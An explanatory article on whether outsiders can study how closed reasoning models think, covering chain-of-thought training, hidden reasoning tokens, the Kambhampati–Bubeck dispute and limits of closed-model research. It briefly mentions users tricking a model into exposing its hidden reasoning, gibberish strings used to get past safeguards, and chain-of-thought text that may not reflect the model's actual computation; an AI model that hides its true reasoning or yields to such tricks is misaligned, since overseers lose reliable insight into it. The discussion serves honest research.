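# Can the internal reasoning of deployed AI models be studied scientifically, or is it a matter of undisclosed product facts?

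## What is a deployed reasoning model, and what is public about it?

A reasoning model is a language model trained, usually by reinforcement learning, to write intermediate text before its final answer. This text is called a chain of thought or reasoning trace. The leading reasoning models in late 2026 are commercial products, including OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 and Google's Gemini models. Their developers sell access but keep the models' designs, trained parameters and raw reasoning private. Researchers disagree about whether outsiders can still find out how these models reason. Some hold that experiments can establish this, as they would for any other object of study. Others hold that outside experiments don't cover the current products, or that the answer is a design detail only the developer can supply.

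### How a model produces text

Language models read and write tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Software splits the user's text into tokens and converts each one into a list of numbers, and these lists pass through a stack of layers. In a transformer, the standard design for language models, each layer has two main steps. The attention step updates each token's list using information from earlier tokens, and the feedforward step then transforms each list separately. The model's weights, which are parameters set during training, determine what each layer computes. After the last layer, the model assigns a probability to every token in its vocabulary, and a sampling procedure uses these probabilities to pick the next token.

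A forward pass is one run of the network from input to next token, and a long answer takes thousands of them. *Quantifying the Necessity of Chain of Thought through Opaque Serial Depth* (Brown-Cohen, Lindner and Shah, 2026) describes how the transformer outputs one token, then takes the full sequence so far as the input for the next pass. Within a pass, information moves only from earlier layers to later ones. A result that emerges in the last layers can reach the first layers again only if the model outputs it as a token and takes that token as input on the next pass. A single pass can do a lot of work in parallel but only a limited number of steps in sequence. Brown-Cohen and colleagues therefore expect that when a task needs a long sequence of steps, the model will do some of the work in the written text. They expect this less of architectures that carry information forward internally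 without writing it out, which is one reason outsiders want to know how closed models are built.

Sebastian Raschka, a machine-learning researcher and author, illustrated the process in September 2026 with a small problem: find two numbers whose sum is 10 and whose product is 21. In its chain of thought, the model first tries 5 and 5, which have the right sum but a product of 25. It then tries 3 and 7, checks the sum and the product, and stops. The final answer can be as short as "3 and 7". Once the model has written that 25 is not 21, those words are part of the input to every later pass and make a different pair of numbers a more likely continuation, so the network needs no separate component for noticing the mistake. The written text serves as a scratch pad, and each extra token adds another forward pass of computation before the model answers.

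The scratch pad holds ordinary text. In *What Is Reasoning*, Ronacher (2026) shows how software separates the reasoning from the answer in GPT-OSS, a model whose weights OpenAI has released. The model emits a special marker that opens an "analysis" channel, writes its reasoning, and then emits another marker that opens the "final" channel. A parser sends the text from each channel to a different place. The model learned in training to keep its reasoning in the analysis channel, but Ronacher notes that a user can sometimes trick a model into putting it elsewhere.

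### How developers train models to reason

DeepSeek, a Chinese AI company, published an unusually full account of this training in *DeepSeek-R1* (2025). Its researchers started from an existing language model and gave it problems in mathematics, coding and logic whose answers a program could check. For each question the model wrote 16 attempts. Simple rules gave an attempt one reward for a correct final answer and another for placing its reasoning between the required markers. The training algorithm then compared each attempt with the rest of its group:

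$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \text{mean}(r)}{\text{std}(r)}$$

Here *r<sub>i</sub>* is the reward of attempt *i*, the mean and standard deviation are taken over the 16 attempts, and *A<sub>i</sub>* is the attempt's "advantage". Suppose that all 16 attempts follow the format but only four reach the right answer. Each correct attempt then has an advantage of about 1.7 and each wrong one about −0.6. The algorithm adjusts the weights to make the text of the correct attempts more probable and the text of the wrong ones less probable, with limits on how much a single update can change the model. The model learns nothing from a question it always gets right or always gets wrong, because all the attempts earn the same reward.

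The rewards did not constrain the content of the reasoning. Even so, the first model that DeepSeek trained this way, DeepSeek-R1-Zero, began writing longer chains of thought in which it checked its work and explored alternatives. At one point in training, the word "wait" suddenly became much more frequent. The model's average score on the 2024 problems of AIME, an American mathematics contest for school students, rose from 15.6% to 77.9%. When the researchers generated many answers to each problem and took the most common one, the score reached 86.7%.

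The chains of thought were also hard to read and sometimes mixed English with Chinese. For its main release, DeepSeek-R1, the company added training on example conversations in a more natural style and a reward for staying in one language. The language reward slightly lowered the model's performance. DeepSeek had to train for readability separately because rewarding correct answers does not by itself produce it.

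The public does not know how closely the leading closed models follow this recipe. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) describes data and training in two short paragraphs. In them, OpenAI confirms that it uses reinforcement learning, through which its models learn to try different strategies and recognise their mistakes, but it does not specify the algorithm, the reward or the amount of training.

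### The model and the system around it

A deployed system such as ChatGPT consists of everything that takes part in answering a question: the model, its hidden instructions, filters, tools, routing and sampling settings. In *How Open Must Language Models be to Enable Reliable Scientific Inference?*, Michaelov, Arnett and colleagues (2026) list many such components, including web search, knowledge bases and customisation based on a user's earlier conversations. They point out that outsiders cannot separate the model's contribution from that of the other components. For example, a system that can call a calculator does better at arithmetic than the language model inside it. If such a system answers "3 and 7", the model may have worked through the pairs in its chain of thought, or the system may have run a line of code.

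A setting that looks like a property of the network can be part of the system around it. Developers let customers choose how much "effort" a model puts into reasoning. Ronacher shows that in GPT-OSS the low setting is a line of text in the system prompt, the instructions that precede the user's message. The weights stay the same, and training has taught the model to vary the length of its reasoning depending on that line. Closed models may work the same way, but customers cannot check whether they do.

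OpenAI can test the model separately from the rest of the product. It ran many of the safety tests in the system card without the system-level safeguards, to learn how the model behaves by itself. Outsiders normally have access only to the complete product, and they can't always tell from its name which model it uses. In one of OpenAI's price lists, "GPT-6 Pro" is GPT-6 Astra, while plain "GPT-6" is a cheaper model, GPT-6 Sol. OpenAI's always-on agents, called dots, also run on Astra. Anthropic offers Claude Mythos 5.2, which has the same capabilities as Claude Fable 5.2, only to organisations that it has verified. An experimenter who reports a result for "GPT-6" has left out much of the information another laboratory would need to repeat the experiment.

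### What customers can see in late 2026

OpenAI introduced hidden reasoning with its o1 models in September 2024. Willison (2024) observed in *Notes on OpenAI's new o1 chain-of-thought models* that customers paid for "reasoning tokens" they could not read. OpenAI's stated reasons for hiding them were user experience, competitive advantage and its wish to monitor the reasoning in unaltered form. The practice is now standard among the leading developers, and the current developer guides from OpenAI and Google, and Anthropic's *Thinking*, set out similar terms.

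| | OpenAI, GPT-6.2 Astra | Anthropic, Claude Fable 5.2 | Google, Gemini 3 series |
|---|---|---|---|
| Raw chain of thought | Withheld | Withheld | Withheld |
| Summary of the reasoning | On request | On request | On request |
| Charge for reasoning | Every reasoning token, at the output rate | Every reasoning token, at the output rate | Every reasoning token, on top of the answer |
| Copy for use in later turns | Encrypted | Encrypted | Encrypted |

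Anthropic uses a different model to summarize the chain of thought, so customers read that model's summary rather than the original text. They can't reliably get the original by asking the model for it, because Anthropic warns that its recent models may refuse to reproduce their internal reasoning in the answer.

The length of the hidden text is easier to learn than its content. OpenAI and Google both return a count of reasoning tokens with each response, and OpenAI says the count usually ranges from a few hundred to tens of thousands. Customers pay for these tokens. According to OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* product page, that model costs $10 per million input tokens and $50 per million output tokens, so 10,000 tokens of hidden reasoning cost 50 cents. The same page lists a context window (the amount of text the model can take into account at once) of 1,050,000 tokens, a maximum output of 128,000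 tokens and a knowledge cutoff of April 30, 2026.

Developers also publish system cards, which report on a model's tests, risks and safeguards. Some of the results in GPT-6 Astra's card come from material that no outsider has, such as a simulation built on more than 54,000 of OpenAI's internal coding tasks. System cards can also contain mistakes. Nineteen days after publishing the card, OpenAI corrected Astra's scores on HealthBench, a set of health-related tests, because it had run the tests with a faulty configuration.

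Less is public about what went into the model. The European Union's AI Act requires a summary of training content, and OpenAI's *Public Summary of Training Content for GPT-6 Astra* (2026) is largely a tick-box form. OpenAI selected "more than 10 trillion tokens" for text and "more than 1 billion images", the highest range in each case. The only large public dataset it named was Common Crawl, a collection of web pages. It also disclosed that earlier models, including GPT-5.6, had generated some of the training data. Researchers cannot tell from the summary whether a particular puzzle was in Astra's training data. OpenAI has also not released Astra's weights or a description of its architecture.

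All these models are closed, meaning the public can use them only through the developer's app or programming interface, while the company keeps the weights and internal states. Anyone with the hardware can download, run and inspect the trained parameters of an open-weight model. Michaelov and colleagues also require a full account of the architecture and enough code to obtain the model's probabilities for every possible next token. A closed model may return only the text that the system releases.

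When a model's weights are public, outsiders can check how it is built. Nanbeige4.2-3B, a small open-weight model from July 2026, has 22 layers. Raschka explains that each token's representation goes through all 22 and then through the same 22 again before the model produces the next token, and anyone can download the model to check this. Press reports attribute a similar technique, known as recurrent depth, to GPT-6 Astra, but OpenAI has not confirmed them. Even with open weights, a developer can withhold the training data and training code.

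### Three kinds of claim

People who argue about how a deployed model reasons often have different kinds of claims in mind, and evidence for one kind may not bear on another.

"It solves this puzzle 90% of the time" is a behaviour claim, a claim about what a system outputs under stated conditions. Anyone with access can test it, without knowing the weights, by posing the puzzle repeatedly and counting the correct answers. Ninety successes in 100 independent attempts would put the true rate within about six percentage points of 90%, and 900 in 1,000 would put it within about two. But the result applies to the system as deployed that day, at that effort setting and with those tools, and the developer can change any of these.

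A product fact is a fact about how a system was built or is run that its developer can look up but has not published. "Astra passes each token through its layers twice" is a product fact if it is true. OpenAI's engineers know whether it is true without running an experiment, because they wrote the code. Outsiders need a disclosure or a leak, or have to infer the answer from indirect signs. The corresponding statement about Nanbeige4.2-3B is public knowledge. OpenAI could publish the answer for Astra but has chosen not to.

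A claim such as "it solves the puzzle by recalling similar ones" is harder to settle. This is a mechanism claim, meaning a claim about how the model's computation produces its answer, and even the developer may not know whether it is true. The developer holds the weights and can record every number the network computes before it answers "3 and 7", but those numbers are not labelled "recall" or "calculation". The chain of thought doesn't settle the question either. A model could have the pair 3 and 7 available from training and still write out a failed attempt with 5 and 5 first, because text of that form earned rewards.

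An outsider can collect some evidence by changing the puzzle. If a system with its tools switched off also finds two numbers whose sum is 1,158 and whose product is 308,997 (they are 417 and 741), it is unlikely to have simply recalled that exact problem. The result would not show which method the model used instead. To learn that, researchers need to examine and alter the network's internal states, and Michaelov and colleagues conclude that nobody outside the company can do such work on a closed model. For open-weight models their answer is "sometimes", because a researcher may also need the training data or the training code.

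Many statements about commercial models combine all three kinds. Suppose someone says that Astra solves harder puzzles than its predecessor because it runs its layers twice. Outsiders can measure the improvement, and OpenAI can look up the number of passes. Testing whether the second pass caused the improvement requires a further experiment, such as training two models that differ only in whether they run their layers twice and comparing them. Outsiders can't run that experiment with access only to the finished product.

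## What do the two sides disagree about?

Researchers from both sides set out their views in *Is AI Reasoning Right for the Wrong Reasons?*, a July 2026 essay in Quanta Magazine. The sharpest disagreement is between Subbarao Kambhampati, a computer scientist at Arizona State University with a background in automated planning, and Sébastien Bubeck, a mathematician at OpenAI. Kambhampati thinks the field has misunderstood why reasoning models work. He complained that people claim abilities early because the claims may eventually come true: "That's not science. That is investment." Bubeck dismissed the critics' papers from summer 2025, putting the word "scientific" in "big, big air quotes". One of them, an Apple study, reported that reasoning models' accuracy collapsed on harder puzzles. Bubeck called its results wrong and blamed a training quirk in models that are now obsolete. He said models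 from GPT-5.5 onwards don't have the problem.

The two men agree on more than this suggests. Kambhampati accepts that the models solve hard problems, and spoke of "wondrous times" when asked about OpenAI's mathematics. Every researcher interviewed for the essay accepted that a failure in a small open model may not appear in the newest commercial one, and Bubeck said it would be interesting to revisit Apple's results. The two disagree about what explains the models' successes, and about whether a chain of thought is good evidence for any explanation.

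### Kambhampati's account

Kambhampati, Valmeekam and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, a paper for the International Conference on Machine Learning, urge researchers to stop describing the text a model writes before its answer as "reasoning" or "thinking". They call it "intermediate tokens". They accept that writing this text makes models more accurate, and that some passages may make sense to a human reader. But they deny that users can rely on it as a series of logical steps leading to the answer, or use it to judge whether the answer is right. They do not object to research into how the text helps the model. They also exempt tool calls, the requests a model sends to other software, because that software must be able to interpret them.

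Their main reason is how the model was trained. DeepSeek's rewards ignored the content of the reasoning, so when the model reached a correct answer after two dead ends and one useful step, training made the dead ends more probable along with the useful step. In Science News' *A look under the hood of DeepSeek's AI models*, Kambhampati said it is strange to train a system only on outcomes and then "delude yourself that it learned something about the process". His group also cites its own experiments, in which models trained on deliberately wrong reasoning traces still reached correct answers.

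Kambhampati and colleagues make a weaker argument about the "aha moment" that DeepSeek's researchers highlighted in their model's output. They say the model has no internal state for the word to describe, because the next forward pass differs from the last one only in having "aha" added to its input. But the earlier pass made "aha" a likely token, and its computation may have included detecting an error. We can't tell from the text alone whether it did.

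Kambhampati hypothesizes that reasoning models perform "approximate retrieval", producing an answer by matching the problem to patterns absorbed from their training text. He places this process between pattern matching and reasoning, but closer to pattern matching. An example from Understanding AI's *OpenAI just unleashed an alien of extraordinary ability* may illustrate the idea. The sum 2 + 5 + 4 + 5 − 12 + 7 − 5 probably appears nowhere in a model's training data, but "2 + 5 = 7" and "7 + 4 = 11" probably do. A model that has seen other long sums broken into steps can write this one out in familiar pieces and arrive at 6.

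In that example the steps are correct. Kambhampati thinks they need not be. He compares the chain of thought to words that a person mumbles to jog their memory, where the exact words hardly matter as long as they bring back something useful. The position paper expresses a version of the idea as an inequality:

$$P(\text{Sol}(\text{LLM}(T + PA), T)) > P(\text{Sol}(\text{LLM}(T), T))$$

*T* is the task, *PA* is some added text (a "prompt augmentation"), LLM(*x*) is the model's output for input *x*, and Sol(*y*, *T*) means that *y* solves the task. The added text raises the probability of a solution. On this view, training teaches the model to write a suitable *PA* for each task, but the inequality doesn't require that text to be true or readable. According to the paper, gibberish strings can also change a model's behaviour, as when attackers use them to get past its safeguards.

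The group calls this idea speculative, and so far it explains little. The inequality would also hold if *PA* were a valid derivation that the model followed line by line. Approximate retrieval needs a sharper prediction, for example that accuracy falls as problems become less like the training data. To test that on a commercial model, outsiders would need to know what its training data contained, which is a product fact that developers don't publish.

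Kambhampati told Science News that it is in general impossible to tell whether a system solves a problem by reasoning or from memory. He was talking about fixed benchmarks, where the objection is sound because the model may have seen the answers. If no experiment of any kind could separate the two, nobody could test his hypothesis either, but researchers can avoid some of the problem by writing new questions.

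### Where the other researchers stand

Melanie Mitchell of the Santa Fe Institute told Quanta Magazine that training models to reason improves their results, that the text they write isn't necessarily faithful to what happens inside them, and that much of that text can be removed. William Merrill of the Toyota Technological Institute at Chicago said a chain of thought isn't guaranteed to mean anything. He had co-written a 2024 paper in which strings of dots could replace readable reasoning.

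The dispute doesn't divide neatly into companies and academics. Pavel Izmailov, who works for both Anthropic and New York University and was on Anthropic's original reasoning-model team, doubts that reinforcement learning gives models an incentive to write faithful chains of thought. Merrill and Izmailov also claim less than Kambhampati does. Even if nothing guarantees that a chain of thought is faithful, it may still be faithful much of the time, and how often is an empirical question.

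Tal Linzen, of New York University and Google, wants a system that can apply an algorithm reliably, and cares less about whether people call that reasoning. Pradeep Dasigi, who helped to train open reasoning models at the Allen Institute for Artificial Intelligence, worries that researchers who take the readable text too seriously may miss better ways of getting accurate answers.

Bubeck objects to the critics partly because he finds it more productive to discuss what models can do than to argue that they do it only for some disappointing reason. But he once proposed the kind of research programme the critics want. In *Physics of AI*, a 2023 talk at Microsoft Research, he recommended studying deep learning as physicists study nature, through controlled experiments and simple mathematical models. One of his examples was a study of how transformers learn to solve small systems of equations.

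### Wishful mnemonics

Part of the disagreement is about names, and it is older than language models. In 1976 the computer scientist Drew McDermott warned against "wishful mnemonics" in a paper called "Artificial Intelligence Meets Natural Stupidity". A mnemonic here is the label a programmer gives to part of a program. A researcher who labels a program's main loop UNDERSTAND has assumed what the research was supposed to show, and may mislead himself and others. McDermott suggested that the researcher call the loop G0034 instead, and then see whether he could convince anyone that G0034 carried out some part of understanding. Mitchell has revived the warning for language models, and the Quanta Magazine essay applies it to "reasoning", "chain of thought" and "thinking tokens". In 2024 Willison also objected to the word "reasoning" because it has no robust definition for language models, but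 he thought it conveyed the idea well enough.

McDermott's remedy works on ordinary sentences about reasoning models. "The model thought longer about the harder problem" becomes "the model produced more tokens before answering the harder problem". The second sentence describes only behaviour, which anyone can check by counting tokens. The first also makes a claim about mechanism, which the count doesn't support. But a bad name isn't evidence about how a program works, and G0034 might still turn out to implement understanding. The same objection applies to Kambhampati's vocabulary, since "retrieval" and "mumbling" also come from descriptions of human memory. He would have to show that the network does something that justifies those words.

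### The unit distance proof

In May 2026 an OpenAI model disproved a famous conjecture in geometry. The unit distance problem is to find the largest number of pairs, among *n* points on a plane, that can be exactly one unit apart. With neighbouring points one unit apart, nine points in a row give eight such pairs, and a three-by-three grid gives twelve. Paul Erdős, who posed the problem in 1946, conjectured that the maximum grows only slightly faster than *n*, as *n*<sup>1+o(1)</sup>, where the o(1) shrinks towards zero as *n* grows. The model found arrangements, for infinitely many values of *n*, with at least *n*<sup>1+δ</sup> pairs, where δ is a fixed number above zero. The mathematician Will Sawin then showed that δ can be 0.014.

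OpenAI (2026) announced that the proof came from a general-purpose reasoning model with no special mathematical training and no added software to search through proof strategies. The Quanta Magazine writer asked Bubeck whether anything outside the chain of thought had helped, such as Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step of a proof. Bubeck seemed to find the question almost nonsensical. He replied, "We have released the chain of thought," and said anyone could look at it. He said the model was "reasoning like a human would" and that humans don't use Lean when they reason.

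OpenAI had released a document that the essay describes as a "rewritten summary", produced by two human experts with the help of Codex, OpenAI's coding agent. OpenAI's announcement called it an "abridged version". Smithsonian Magazine's *Mathematicians Puzzled Over a Famous Problem for 80 Years* reported that the company had not released the original output, and according to Scientific American's *OpenAI announces AI's biggest math breakthrough yet*, no outside expert had seen it.

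The editing doesn't matter for the proof. OpenAI had also polished the proof's exposition with Codex, but mathematicians could check every line, and they found it valid. The editing matters a great deal for claims about how the model found the proof, which mathematicians did make. In *Remarks on the Disproof of the Unit Distance Conjecture*, by Alon, Bloom and colleagues, Arul Shankar observes that most of the model's "thoughts" tried to build a counterexample, and takes this as a sign of good intuition, a willingness to try long shots or a taste for constructions. Abridging the chain of thought could have changed that proportion unintentionally. The paper also discusses why the model chose number fields whose degrees are powers of three, when powers of two would have been a bit simpler to write down. Its best clue is a line in the chain of thought about "nuisances" in the simpler case, which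 is reasonable evidence if the line was in the original.

Timothy Gowers wrote that a lot of additional "actual thought" might be going on behind each step of what the model presents as its chain of thought. Nobody could rule this out by reading more of the text, even if the original were published.

The proof doesn't settle the disagreement between Kambhampati and Bubeck either. The ideas it uses were already in the literature, and Melanie Matchett Wood, another of the mathematicians, complained that the model had not credited closely related work. Bubeck himself told Scientific American that the model had not invented anything fundamentally new, but had "executed like an amazing mathematician". Kambhampati could say that the model retrieved known techniques and stitched them together, and Bubeck could answer that combining known techniques into a valid new argument is what people normally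 mean by mathematical reasoning. So far the two descriptions don't predict different results.

### The case that the answer is a product fact

Nobody in the essay lays out this argument in full. Bubeck's answer to Apple and the developers' secrecy supply most of it, and the strongest version would run as follows:

1. The newest systems differ from the ones that outsiders have studied.
2. Developers keep secret the differences that affect reasoning.
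3. A finding about one system applies to another only if the two are alike in whatever produced the finding.
4. So outsiders cannot know whether their findings apply to the newest systems, and only the developers can say how those systems reason.

The first premise is true but isn't enough by itself, because the systems must also differ in a way that matters. Bubeck's training quirk would be such a difference, though the essay gives no details. The second premise is mostly true of the leading companies.

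Gary Marcus, a scientist, author and critic of the AI companies, attacked the early research on GPT-4, including a paper by Bubeck and his Microsoft colleagues that credited the model with a form of general intelligence. In *The Sparks of AGI?* (2023), Marcus objected that nobody could seriously test that claim without access to the training data. He wrote that Coca-Cola may keep its formula secret, but that he would not give the company scientific credit for advances nobody else could examine. Bubeck had a similar concern about data. In an interview for Microsoft Research's *AI Frontiers* (2023), he said that GPT-4 might have seen all the standard benchmarks in training, so high scores on them could not be taken at face value. In another post, Marcus went further and argued that without disclosure, nobody knew how to predict GPT-4's failures. That overstates the problem, because repeated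 testing can reveal where a system tends to fail even when its design is secret.

Repeated testing also avoids the problem raised by the third premise. The premise is a fair rule for reasoning from an old system to a new one, but researchers can check whether a new system has an old weakness by giving it the same puzzles. The argument therefore fails against behaviour claims, though it is stronger against mechanism claims. If an experimenter examines the internals of a small open-weight model and finds that it solves sums in a certain way, that alone is weak evidence about how Astra solves them.

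The last step goes too far, because a developer that knows every difference between two models may still not know how either of them reasons. And if outsiders can't confirm that the newest models work by approximate retrieval, they also can't confirm that those models reason like humans.

### The case that it is a scientific question

The opposing argument treats a trained model as something to investigate, even though people built it:

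1. Trained models behave in regular ways that researchers can reproduce under stated conditions.
2. Researchers can discover and test these regularities without knowing how the developer built the model.
3. Training shapes the procedures a model uses, and a description of its design and training does not reveal what they are.
4. So how a model reasons is a question for experiment, for its developer as well as for outsiders.

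Jamie Simon, a researcher who wants a physics of neural networks, holds a view of this kind. In Imbue's *Learning mechanics*, he uses the title to name a mathematical science of how networks learn and behave. He contrasts it with mechanistic interpretability, which takes trained networks apart to find out what their components do. He likens that field to biology. Researchers in either field would still have work to do if every company published its designs.

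The regularities in the first premise can be statistical. Understanding AI's *OpenAI's math breakthrough played to AI's strengths* reports that, with the largest token budget OpenAI tried, its internal model disproved the unit distance conjecture in about half of its attempts. Nobody can predict which attempt will succeed, but the rate is a fact about the model that further attempts could confirm or correct. Outsiders can't run those attempts on an internal model, but they could try the publicly available GPT-5.5. Xiao Ma, a postdoctoral researcher, found that it could also disprove the conjecture after a small hint.

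The second premise holds for behaviour but is much weaker for mechanism, because different procedures can produce the same answers. Two students may both get 391 for 17 × 23, one by long multiplication and the other by remembering that it equals 20² − 3². Their answers to this one question won't show which student used which method, but their answers to a well-chosen set of questions might. Outsiders can try the same approach with closed models.

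DeepSeek provides good evidence for the third premise. The company published its training recipe, released the model's weights and submitted the work to peer review at *Nature*. Kambhampati, one of the reviewers, told Science News that DeepSeek "basically showed its hand", but that it was premature to draw conclusions about what goes on inside its models. The disclosure was still useful, because Kambhampati's main argument about the training depends on it.

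The conclusion follows, but it doesn't give outsiders the means to do the experiments. How Astra reasons can be a scientific question even though OpenAI holds most of the equipment needed to answer it. The two arguments therefore conflict less directly than their supporters' tone suggests, and much of the remaining disagreement becomes clearer when the disputed statements are considered one at a time.

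| Disputed statement | Kind of claim | What would settle it |
|---|---|---|
| Models since GPT-5.5 avoid the failures that Apple reported | Behaviour | Giving them the same puzzles |
| A training quirk caused those failures | Product fact and mechanism | Training records, and a comparison model without the quirk |
| The unit distance model used no outside software | Product fact | OpenAI's records of the run |
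| The released summary fairly represents the original chain of thought | Product fact | Publication of the original |
| The model reasons as a human would | Mechanism | An agreed definition, then experiments on the model's internal states |
| Reasoning models work by approximate retrieval | Mechanism | A sharper prediction, access to the training data and similar experiments |

### Right answers for the right reasons

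Bubeck could accept the scientific argument and still doubt that the question deserves so much attention. He told Quanta Magazine that his aim is to build models that solve important problems and speed up research. Mitchell, who is no enthusiast, gave the best comparison for his case. AlphaFold, Google's system for predicting protein structures, relies on statistical associations so complex that nobody knows what they are. Biologists use it anyway, and they can compare its predictions with structures measured in the laboratory. Mathematicians are in an even better position, because they can check a proof completely without knowing where it came from.

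Mitchell and Izmailov also brought up chess. In the 1990s a computer beat the world champion, Garry Kasparov, through brute-force search, which many people had not imagined could be enough. This supports Bubeck's point that a strange method can produce excellent results. But it undermines his remark about human-like reasoning, because it shows how little an impressive result reveals about the process behind it. The comparison is limited because programmers wrote the chess computer's search procedure and knew what it was, whereas nobody wrote the procedures that a reasoning model acquires in training.

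Mitchell nevertheless wants systems that give the right answer for the right reason, "so you can trust these things", including in fields where checking is hard. Testing behaviour can meet part of this demand. Linzen's standard is that a system should apply an algorithm reliably. Researchers could test this by giving it many versions of a problem, with larger numbers or unfamiliar wording, and looking for the point at which it fails. No set of tests covers every case, though. Kambhampati and colleagues would rather have users or independent software verify the solution, and in mathematics and programming that advice suits Bubeck's approach well. It is less help to a doctor who asks a model about an unusual combination of drugs and has no quick way to check the reply. The doctor needs some reason to think that the model's good record on familiar cases extends to this one, which could come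 from tests on similar cases or from knowledge of how the model gets its answers.

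## What can experiments on a closed model establish?

Tests on similar cases can reassure the doctor only if the doctor's system behaves like the one tested. Nobody outside the company can be sure of that with a closed model, and some researchers have concluded that such models have no place in science. A month after OpenAI released GPT-4, Rogers (2023) argued in *Closed AI Models Make Bad Baselines*, a post with contributions from nine other language researchers, that for research purposes closed models "cannot be meaningfully studied".

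Rogers thought that experimenters would be at a disadvantage whatever result they got. If a test shows that a closed model can do something, the explanation may lie in training data that nobody else can inspect. For example, ChatGPT could play chess, though badly, but this is less surprising given that its training text contained a lot of chess. If a test shows a failure, the company can train the next version on the published examples, and the next researcher will then be testing a model that has already seen them.

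Even Rogers thought that outsiders could learn something from a closed model. Rogers's practical proposal, much narrower than the post's slogan, was that reviewers should stop demanding that every new paper compare its results with a model that is not "open and reasonably reproducible". Rogers accepted that GPT-4's scores are an "existence proof" of what some combination of methods and data can achieve, and called independent analysis of commercial systems "strictly necessary".

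### Three obstacles

In March 2026, Michaelov and colleagues asked which research questions scientists can answer using a closed model. They identified three obstacles and call the first the versioning problem. A name such as GPT-4o may refer to different systems from one month to the next, because developers update their models and the software around them, sometimes without announcing it. At the time, GPT-4o had three dated versions, and the undated name could point to a different one after each release.

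A dated version lasts only as long as the company keeps it running. On a Monday in March 2023, OpenAI announced that it would stop supporting Codex, an early code-writing model, by Thursday. (The company's present coding agent has the same name.) About a hundred academic papers had used the model, according to AI Snake Oil's *OpenAI's policies hinder reproducible research on language models*. After complaints, OpenAI let researchers apply for further access for a limited time.

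Credit assignment is the problem of separating a model's contribution from that of the system around it. A hidden calculator is the obvious example, but the software that picks each token from the network's probabilities can matter just as much. Suppose the network gives "7" a probability of 60% and "9" a probability of 40%, and 7 is correct. A system that always picks the most probable token will be right every time, while one that samples in proportion to the probabilities will be right about 60% of the time, even though the weights are the same. Hidden instructions can have a similar effect, because language models are very sensitive to small changes in wording.

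The remaining obstacle Michaelov and colleagues identify is information restriction. A closed model returns text, but many tests need probabilities. In one such test, a camper who forgot her pillow fills an old sweater with something instead. Researchers want to know whether the model gives "leaves" a higher probability than "water", even if neither is its first choice. They could ask the model which word makes more sense, but that is a different task, and a model can be better at one than the other. Asking the doctor's system how confident it is doesn't help much either, because if it writes that it is 90% sure of a diagnosis, that number may not match the probability the network gave to its answer.

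Repeated sampling can recover some of the missing information. If 300 of 1,000 answers are "leaves", the system produces that word about 30% of the time. But it would take about 100,000 samples to see a word with a probability of one in 100,000 once, and some sampling methods never choose such unlikely words.

### Which research goals survive

Michaelov and colleagues apply these obstacles to six research goals:

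| Research goal | Is a closed model enough? | Is an open-weight model enough? |
|---|---|---|
| Existence proof: showing that some system can do a task | Yes | Yes |
| Producing solutions that someone can check | Yes | Yes |
| Evaluation: finding out how a model behaves on given inputs | Only in principle, with versioning solved | Yes |
| Comparison of two or more models | Only in principle, with versioning and credit assignment solved | Yes |
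| Behavioural interpretability: inferring how a model works from its outputs | Only in principle, with all three problems solved | Yes |
| Mechanistic interpretability: finding out how a model works from its internal states | No | Sometimes |

One success by a closed system is enough for an existence proof, and later updates can't undo it. If a system solved a problem in May, a system that could solve it existed in May. This is a modest claim, because the system might fail the next 999 attempts, and the success must be credited to everything that took part, including any staff who helped. Likewise, one genuine transcript of a chatbot giving dangerous advice establishes that this can happen.

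Checkable solutions, such as the disproof of the unit distance conjecture, are safe too, because their value doesn't depend on where they came from. Michaelov and colleagues also make an exception for research on how commercial systems affect people, since someone who wants to know how students react to ChatGPT has to study ChatGPT.

Evaluation is harder because a researcher who reports 90% accuracy usually means it as a prediction that the model will do about as well next week. Developers could make such predictions safer by letting users specify an exact version, keeping old versions available and giving trustworthy assurances that nothing else has changed. Michaelov and colleagues knew of no company that did all of this. They conclude that findings apply reliably only to the particular runs that produced them, which is too strict, because a score from 1,000 runs yesterday is good evidence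 about today. That evidence weakens as time passes, and weakens further after the developer announces an update.

Their table is also stricter about comparison than their argument requires, since they accept elsewhere in the paper that researchers could evaluate and compare closed systems as complete commercial products if versioning were solved. A hospital can choose between two products without knowing which component makes one better, but a researcher would need to know that to attribute the difference to a new training method.

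In mechanistic work on an open-weight model, a researcher who suspects that certain components carry out addition can switch them off and see whether the model starts getting sums wrong. With a closed model, researchers are limited to behavioural interpretability, such as checking the model's multiplications for errors typical of one method. This could rule out some procedures, as long as the model isn't using a calculator.

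### The prime-number dispute

The standard example of the versioning problem also shows how a test can be misread. *How Is ChatGPT's Behavior Changing over Time?* (Chen, Zaharia and Zou, 2023) compared OpenAI's March and June 2023 versions of GPT-4. One task was to decide whether a number is prime, and the prompt told the model to think step by step and then answer yes or no. The version of the paper first posted in July 2023 reported that GPT-4's accuracy had fallen from 97.6% to 2.4%. Scientific American's *Yes, AI Models Can Get Worse over Time* described this as "a complete reversal in apparent accuracy".

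The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor examined the data and found that all 500 numbers in the test were prime, so a model that called every number prime would have scored 100%. In AI as Normal Technology's *Is GPT-4 getting worse over time?*, they reported testing GPT-4 on 500 composite (non-prime) numbers. The March version almost always called these prime too, while the June version almost always called them composite. They concluded that GPT-4's default answer had changed and that neither version was any good at the task.

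Chen and colleagues then added 500 composite numbers of their own. In the revised preprint of October 2023, GPT-4's accuracy falls from 84.0% to 51.1%. When the *Harvard Data Science Review* published the paper in 2024, its abstract gave the same figures, rounded to 84% and 51%. The revised preprint breaks down the answers in enough detail to work out the accuracy on each kind of number:

| Model version | Primes | Composites | All 1,000 numbers |
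|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4, March 2023 | 97.6% | 70.4% | 84.0% |
| GPT-4, June 2023 | 2.4% | 99.8% | 51.1% |
| GPT-3.5, March 2023 | 14.8% | 84.4% | 49.6% |
| GPT-3.5, June 2023 | 86.8% | 65.6% | 76.2% |

Michaelov and colleagues write that performance on this test varied "by up to 60%", but overall accuracy changed by only 33 points for GPT-4 and 27 for GPT-3.5. They may have meant the share of individual answers that changed between versions, which was about 60% for both models.

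The table confirms that the June version of GPT-4 did little more than give a fixed answer, since a model that always replied "composite" would score 50%. The March version looks much better than Narayanan and Kapoor's verdict that all the models were "equally awful" would suggest. But the two teams used different composites. Narayanan and Kapoor excluded every number with a factor below 30, so that a model couldn't use shortcuts such as checking the last digit. Chen and colleagues drew theirs at random from the numbers between 1,000 and 20,000, and about two-thirds of the composites in that range end in an even digit or a 5.

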